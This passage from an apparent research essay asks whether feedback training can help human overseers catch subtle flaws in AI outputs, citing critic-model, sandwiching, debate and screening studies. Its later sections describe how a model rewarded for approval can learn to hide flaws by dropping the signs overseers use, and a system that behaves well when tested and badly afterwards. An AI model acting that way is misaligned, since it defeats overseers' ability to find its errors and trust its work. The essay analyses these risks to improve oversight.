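The reviewers McAleese and colleagues tested had far more time, typically spending about fifty minutes on each piece of code. They were contractors who rated outputs for ChatGPT's training, and they had a median of five years' experience with Python. Other contractors had inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew what there was to find.

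ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write criticisms, each caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. The researchers attribute most of the gap to three things: people made fewer comments, they often lacked knowledge of a particular programming library, and some of the bugs were very hard. More practice at reviewing might lengthen the comments, but it would not teach reviewers the libraries they didn't know.

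Reviewers wrote more complete criticisms when they started from CriticGPT's comments than when they worked alone. They also reported more bugs that did not exist, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself. Lists of signs for spotting generated faces likewise raised both hits and false alarms. These teams worked on natural bugs that a person had already caught, which tend to be easier than the inserted ones, so the results are weak evidence about natural bugs that everybody misses.

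The researchers also rechecked answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem in one of these answers, a person who read the claim agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated these answers again without CriticGPT's help, 6% received similarly poor ratings. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT had claimed to find a problem.

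### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer models have not made the task easier. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a test of critical thinking. Each answer gave reasoning and then a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight answers were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had changed only the conclusion.

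| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% | 19% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% | 21% | 0.3 |

(The rates are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, and d′ follows from them.)

The wrong conclusions no longer matched the arguments above them, a contradiction similar to those that once gave GPT-2 away. People still accepted about half or more of them. The differences between answer lengths are much less certain, because each wrong-answer figure depends on only two or three questions, and the plausible range for medium-length answers runs from 36% to 71%. The mistakes also came from the researchers, so people might do better or worse on errors that GPT-5 makes unprompted.

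Surface features may explain part of the difficulty. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and fluent writing could hide factual errors. These evaluators used formality to decide whether to trust an answer, while the Czech judges seem to have expected a machine to write formally. A reader could therefore learn from feedback that formality is a poor guide to origin and still trust formal answers.

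Evaluators may also give too much weight to a model's general reliability. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. They argue that any method of helping people check a model should produce better results than simply accepting its answers. This is difficult when the model is good. If it is right nine times in ten, a reviewer's hit rate must be more than nine times their false-alarm rate to improve on accepting everything. With the best rates in the table above, 54% and 19%, a reviewer would be right about 78% of the time, compared with 90% for simple acceptance. Accuracy isn't the only consideration, though, because catching a dangerous error can be worth many false alarms.

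Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier work in which people had seemed to check models well using simple methods. They conclude that those people probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

### Teaching people where a model fails

None of these studies trained evaluators by correcting them after each judgment of a model's output, as Milička and colleagues did for judgments of origin. Other studies may have done so, but these results don't show how much such training raises hits, how many false alarms it adds, or whether it carries over to another model. Dou and colleagues gave the readers who marked errors a course and a test, but had no untrained group to compare them with.

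The closest experiment taught people which subjects a model is bad at. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions on various subjects. The participants then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again.

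Eighteen of the 20 people improved at predicting when the model would fail, by a large average of 0.88 standard deviations. But there was no untrained group for comparison, and some of the gain may have come from going over the same questions twice. People saw only the questions, not the model's answers, so they learned when to be careful but not how to find a mistake. Knowing that the model is weak at number theory would not help someone choose between two of its proofs.

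Prediction accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, though it rose from 13% to 87% on global facts. Each of these figures may depend on only a question or two. The researchers think that people applied some of the descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. Trainees with a list of artefacts come to see flaws in real photographs in the same way.

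An earlier experiment with the same lessons instead measured how accurate people's final answers were when they had the model's help, and found no improvement. Stringham and colleagues point out that a person may know the model is likely to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question. An overseer can at least reject a doubtful output without supplying a better one.

Lessons of this kind can help only up to a point, much like lists of visible errors in faces. Stringham and colleagues looked for topics in school mathematics on which a model gave at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such topics, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which contained 11.2% of its errors. Someone who rejected every GPT-4o answer on that topic would still miss almost nine in ten of its mistakes, and could wrongly reject up to two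 correct answers for each error caught.

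## The argument from detection training to the training of overseers

About half an hour of training taught one group of people to pick out most generated faces. Perhaps practice and correction could also teach overseers to notice subtle flaws in the work of AI systems that know more than they do. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, counts working out how to train human workers among the things that might help people supervise such systems. The argument from detection training to overseers has five premises:

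1. Feedback can lift people from chance to useful discrimination.
2. Subtle flaws leave regularities that people can perceive.
3. Overseers can get enough correctly labelled examples to learn from.
4. The skill still works on new systems, including systems trained to win approval.
5. The errors that remain are tolerable at the rate at which flaws really occur.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, so it can be doubtful even if each is fairly plausible. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, should give all five together only about a 33% chance.

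### Two conditions for trusting intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein had studied people with good intuitions, such as experienced fire commanders, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and people must have the chance to learn those cues through long practice, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

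Their examples include nurses in intensive care units for newborns, who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found a range of cues, some new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then taught these cues to new nurses. Experts who forecast political events years ahead, by contrast, do no better than untrained newspaper readers, probably because such events are too complex to predict. Confidence doesn't show which kind of expert someone is, since people without skill can feel just as sure.

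Experiments on detecting machine-made items meet the feedback condition by design, because the experimenter knows who or what made each item and can show participants the right answer immediately. An overseer of a stronger system may have no one who can tell them the right answer.

### Whether feedback would teach overseers anything

Feedback helped the Czech readers judge whether a person or a machine wrote a text. But much of their improvement came from dropping a false belief, and people who start without that belief have less to gain from feedback.

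Overseers probably do have false beliefs that training could correct. When deciding whether an answer was correct, evaluators have relied on persuasive arguments, formality and the number of citations. Where these cues are misleading, repeated corrections should weaken people's trust in them.

However, one test on a task much like an overseer's found almost no learning. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), eight people each answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable AI assistant. Four answered exam questions on specialised subjects, and the other four had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story. They were shown the correct answer after each attempt. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves, and three of the eight did not improve at all.

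The researchers had expected people to learn little about the subject matter because the questions were so varied. But people could also have learned when to believe the assistant, and they thought they had. Those answering exam questions came to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Either they learned this early, or it made little difference to their scores. By a rough calculation, an experiment of this size could also have failed to detect a real gain of five or six points.

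### Whether subtle flaws leave signs

Feedback can teach people to use a sign only if there is one, and nothing in the tone or style of the proof about divisibility by 6 showed that it was flawed.

Useful signs can also lie below the surface, though. A mathematician may feel uneasy whenever a proof uses a general rule without stating its conditions, but only if she knows that the rule has conditions. Training might sharpen the attention of people who know the subject, but it could hardly replace that knowledge.

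Some flaws recur in recognisable forms. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) sorts the faults in code from early models into patterns, and programmers who used such models reported meeting the same patterns. They found most of the faults easy to diagnose, except when a program misinterpreted the request or failed on an unusual input. In both cases the code may look normal, and to find the fault the reader has to know what the user wanted or think of the unusual input.

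Experts can also detect some errors in an AI judge's assessments. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. They rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, which gives a d′ of about 1.1.

Kahneman and Klein add that expertise is usually patchy. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging hard figures such as the money customers owe but much worse at judging signs of fraud. An overseer could likewise become good at finding arithmetic errors but remain poor at finding flaws that a system's training has helped to hide. Being good at the first task might then make the overseer overconfident about the second.

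### Planted flaws

The simplest way to get a reliable label is to create the flaw deliberately, as McAleese and colleagues did when they had contractors insert bugs into code. Airports have long done something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real luggage, then tells screeners whether they caught them. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback.

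Planted targets can improve detection of real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find a letter T among Ls. The students got no feedback on the ordinary displays, only 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that were known to contain a T, and giving feedback on them, helped the students find more Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

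But the benefit did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. In a second experiment, people searched for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were the same letter, people got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at items resembling the target they had met most often in the planted displays. A fourth experiment suggested that planting worked by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. Planted flaws may therefore keep overseers alert to kinds of flaw they already know, without teaching them much about new ones.

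People may also learn to tell which images are planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 of the altered X-ray images. By their ratings, 34% showed either an artefact, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the weapon was among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag. A screener who learned to spot these flaws would score well on planted images but might catch no more real weapons.

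Flaws that people plant in an AI system's work have a similar problem, since *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* reports that the models' bugs generally differed from human ones. The two bug patterns that were hardest to diagnose were more like human mistakes, so people may be able to plant some of the difficult flaws realistically. But they can plant only flaws they can think of, in work they understand well enough to know it was sound beforehand.

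When flawed examples are scarce, people can be trained on sound ones. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items and could then search luggage effectively for threats. Overseers would have plenty of sound examples to train on. If one output in a hundred is flawed, a trainer could label every output "sound" without checking and be right 99% of the time. However, a gun stands out because it belongs to none of the permitted categories, whereas a false step in a proof can look exactly like a valid one.

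### Outcomes that emerge later

The quality of some outputs becomes clear later, as when a program crashes or a forecast turns out to be wrong. The trainer then gets a label even if nobody could have judged the output when it was produced.

The delay matters because feedback may need to be very quick to build some kinds of skill. Valentin, Maddox and Ashby (2014), in *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning*, review experiments on categories that are hard to describe with a simple rule. People learned these best when feedback came half a second after the answer, and much less well when it came after 2.5 seconds or more. Delays of up to ten seconds did not affect the learning of simple rules. *Supervisory control of declarative and procedural responding* adds that giving feedback in batches of six also impaired learning of the hard-to-describe categories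 but not of simple rules, and that nearly everyone in these experiments resorted to explicit rules.

Psychologists disagree about why. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) note in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* that the difference disappeared in a study where both tasks depended on the same number of features. Whatever the reason, trainers could avoid the delay by saving each output until its outcome is known, then showing it to trainees and correcting them immediately. The drawback is that the examples would come from an older system.

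A more serious problem is that outcomes do not expose every flaw. The flawed proof about 6 reaches a true conclusion, so relying on that conclusion would not reveal the flaw. Good advice can also turn out badly through bad luck. If an overseer rejects an output and nobody uses it, there is no outcome to show whether the rejection was a mistake, so the overseer cannot learn from false alarms.

The overseer's own decisions can also distort the feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, and so gave them the disease. An overseer might send suspicious outputs for thorough testing and let the rest through. Testers would find more flaws in those outputs because they looked harder, and the overseer's suspicions would seem justified.

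### Answers that experts know and trainees do not

The remaining source of labels is people who know more than the trainees. Cotra calls the experimental design "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. In one of her examples, people who cannot program try to get a coding model to perform as well as it would if expert software engineers had trained it. In another, people try to do the same with a translation model, though they barely know one of the two languages. The less skilled group stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are.

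The experts must not help until the end, when they assess how well the others have done. Bowman and colleagues relaxed this rule by using an answer key instead of experts and showing the answer after each question, which they say has no counterpart in real oversight. They planned to let people in later experiments practise on a different task. Experts could label that practice task, and the test would then show whether trainees could manage without the labels.

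Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures a method by the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve with it. The results from Bowman and colleagues can be read in much the same way:

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
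| Experts, or readers with unlimited time (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |
| Share of the gap closed | 55% | 63% |

(The last row compares people with the assistant against people alone.)

People closed more than half of the gap, but the assistant's help explains this far better than feedback does, since their accuracy hardly rose as they worked. They also became very confident, but on exam questions where the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, only 81% of the answers were right.

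Sandwiching leaves out the questions that no expert can answer, which are the ones where people would most need a trained overseer. Cotra replies that a method that works for people at several levels of skill has a good chance of still working when models go from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. That argument is reasonable for small steps, but it gives little reason to expect the method to work with much stronger systems.

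A commenter on her post is less hopeful, even about the situations that sandwiching does cover. The commenter compares them to a business owner working with a lawyer, where the owner knows what a contract should achieve but not the law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. People have faced this problem for centuries, and the commenter thinks they still have no good solution.

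### What wrong labels cost

Some labels from any of these sources will be wrong. Suppose that a trainee has found a rule with accuracy a, and that a share e of the labels are wrong at random. The rule will seem right when the rule and label are both right or both wrong, which happens with probability

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = ½ + (1 − 2e)(a − ½)

If 20% of the labels are wrong, a rule that is right 65% of the time will seem right only 59% of the time. Its lead over guessing shrinks from 15 points to 9. The number of trials needed to notice a small lead is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the lead, so the trainee needs about (15/9)², or 2.8, times as many.

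| Wrong labels | Apparent accuracy of a 65% rule | Trials needed, compared with perfect labels | Trials for the expected lead to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 1 | 44 |
| 10% | 62% | 1.6 | 69 |
| 20% | 59% | 2.8 | 123 |
| 30% | 56% | 6.3 | 278 |
| 40% | 53% | 25 | 1,111 |

(A standard error measures how much a score tends to vary by luck. A lead of two is a common threshold for ruling luck out.)

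People can start using a rule before the evidence for it is this strong, as the Czech readers seem to have done within 17 pairs. The exact number of trials needed is therefore less informative than how many times larger it becomes when some labels are wrong.

Random errors in feedback slow learning, but trainees can still find the right rule with enough practice, whereas systematic errors can teach them the wrong one. Suppose an expert labels 200 outputs, of which 100 are sound, 50 have an obvious flaw and 50 have a subtle flaw, and mistakes all the subtly flawed ones for sound. A trainee who judges every output correctly will be told that 50 answers are wrong and will score 75%. A trainee who copies the expert's mistakes will score 100%, although only 75% of those answers are correct. The feedback then trains people to overlook the flaws they most need to find, and more practice makes this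 worse.

Correct labels for natural flaws also take a long time to collect. If one output in a hundred is flawed, finding 20 examples means checking about 2,000 outputs. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers typically spent 50 minutes on a piece of code. At that rate, the work would take one person about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. If the checkers miss half of the flaws, they would need to check about 4,000 outputs. Trainers could save time by checking only outputs that users complain about or that another model flags, but they would then collect only the kinds of flaw that users or the other model detect.

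### New systems and systems trained for approval

Even a well-trained overseer may have learned only how one system goes wrong. People who had edited a lot of ChatGPT's writing could mostly recognise articles from newer models too, but one of them failed badly when a model began to write informally. The next system may also be more capable, which would make the overseer's job harder.

According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues (2025) tested several oversight methods in four games, including one about finding weaknesses planted in code. Every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate, in which a judge hears arguments for and against an answer, did best. But these results don't show how much training human overseers would help.

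There is also little evidence that help with one question prepares people for another. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges answered questions about scientific and technological discoveries, and a debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

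Training a system to win overseers' approval creates a different problem. Suppose overseers learn to reject vaguely worded proofs, because vague wording is more common in flawed proofs than in sound ones. If developers then reward a model for proofs that these overseers accept, the model can get more reward by writing precisely, whether or not its reasoning is valid. Once vague wording is equally common in flawed and sound proofs, rejecting vague proofs works no better than guessing.

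Developers could delay this by using some overseers' verdicts only for a final check, not for training. But if the developers kept changing the system until it passed, some information about those verdicts would still leak into it. A better protection is for overseers to look for the flaw itself. If they reject a proof because it applies a rule about primes to the number 6, a model can satisfy them only by correcting the mistake or by hiding it better. Approval training would then at least sometimes reward better reasoning.

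None of this helps if a system behaves well whenever it is being tested and badly later. Cotra says she is very uncertain how much her proposed research would help with this danger, though she expects milder cases to appear first, which researchers could study. Until then, overseers would have no examples of the behaviour to practise on.

### Errors at the real frequency of flaws

The experts in *EduPanel* saw errors far more often than an overseer of a good system would. If only 1% of outputs were flawed and the experts' detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, then out of 1,000 outputs they would catch about 4 of the 10 flawed ones and wrongly reject 99 sound ones. Only about 4% of their rejections would be correct, and the share of flawed outputs among those they accepted would fall from 1% to 0.6%.

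Training might improve this somewhat. If it raised their d′ by 0.36, as feedback did for the Czech readers, and left false alarms at 10%, they would catch about 58% of the flaws, or nearly 6 of the 10. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so these figures may be too optimistic unless planted flaws keep the overseers alert.

The false alarms matter less if rejected outputs simply go to a slower, more reliable check. About 100 outputs would need that check instead of 1,000, which could be a very good trade-off. But a better check may not exist for a system that outperforms every available expert, and it wouldn't catch flaws in the outputs that overseers accept. Missing four in ten flaws might be fine for restaurant recommendations but unacceptable for software that controls a power station.

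Overseers also have to act on what they notice. The experts in *EduPanel* changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI system was wrong and in 17% of cases where it was right. They often disagreed with a planted error but left their rating unchanged.

### The case for a trainable skill

The hopeful reading is that detection is a perceptual skill that researchers have barely begun to train. Jim Tanaka, whose laboratory repeated the generated-face experiment in Canada, says in MacLaurin's article that people can train AI detection "like other forms of perceptual expertise". Such expertise usually takes many hours to develop. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that airport screeners need computer-based training at the start and throughout their careers to detect threats well. Most people in the detection studies trained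 for half an hour or less, so their results don't show what longer training could achieve.

The different sources of labels can also make up for one another's weaknesses. Trainers can plant flaws that rarely occur naturally, use outcomes to find flaws that nobody thought to plant, and ask experts about flaws with no visible outcome. Trainees who already know the subject could then learn where to focus. They could make some mistakes as long as they were good enough at deciding which outputs need a closer look.

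### The case for small, local gains

A sceptic can point out that the experiments were run under favourable conditions. The trainees who improved most at judging faces practised on images from one family of generators, with labels that were always correct, and a third or a half of the faces in their tests were fake. Even so, many other lessons produced small gains or mostly made people more suspicious, and the benefit of one set of hints had largely faded after two weeks.

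Airport screening is also a misleading comparison, because trainers know what a gun is and guns change little from year to year. Neither is true of flaws in the work of a stronger system. The three sources of labels do not fully make up for one another either, because all three can miss a flaw that nobody understands. Nobody can plant or label such a flaw, and it may cause harm before any outcome reveals it.

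### What would favour each reading

The most useful experiment would train people on planted flaws and test them on natural ones that other evidence later confirmed. An untrained group would take the same test, told to be suspicious enough to raise as many false alarms as the trained group. If the trained group caught more natural flaws, that would strongly favour the hopeful reading. An improvement limited to planted flaws, or to the kinds of flaw used in training, would favour the sceptical one.

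A sandwiching experiment could test whether training still works as the gap in ability between overseers and the system they oversee grows. School leavers, undergraduates and doctoral students in the same subject could practise on outputs that professors had labelled, then judge new outputs without feedback. Similar gains in all three groups would give some support to Cotra's expectation that good methods will continue to work. If only the doctoral students improved, training would seem to help only people who already know nearly enough to judge the answers.

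Researchers could also reward one copy of a model when trained overseers approve its answers, and leave another copy unchanged. New overseers with the same training would then judge pairs of sound and flawed answers from each copy, with both answers in a pair written in the same style. If they caught as many flaws in the rewarded copy's answers as in the other's, they would probably be detecting the flaws themselves. If they caught far fewer, it would mean that the rewarded copy had learned to avoid the signs they relied on while still making mistakes.
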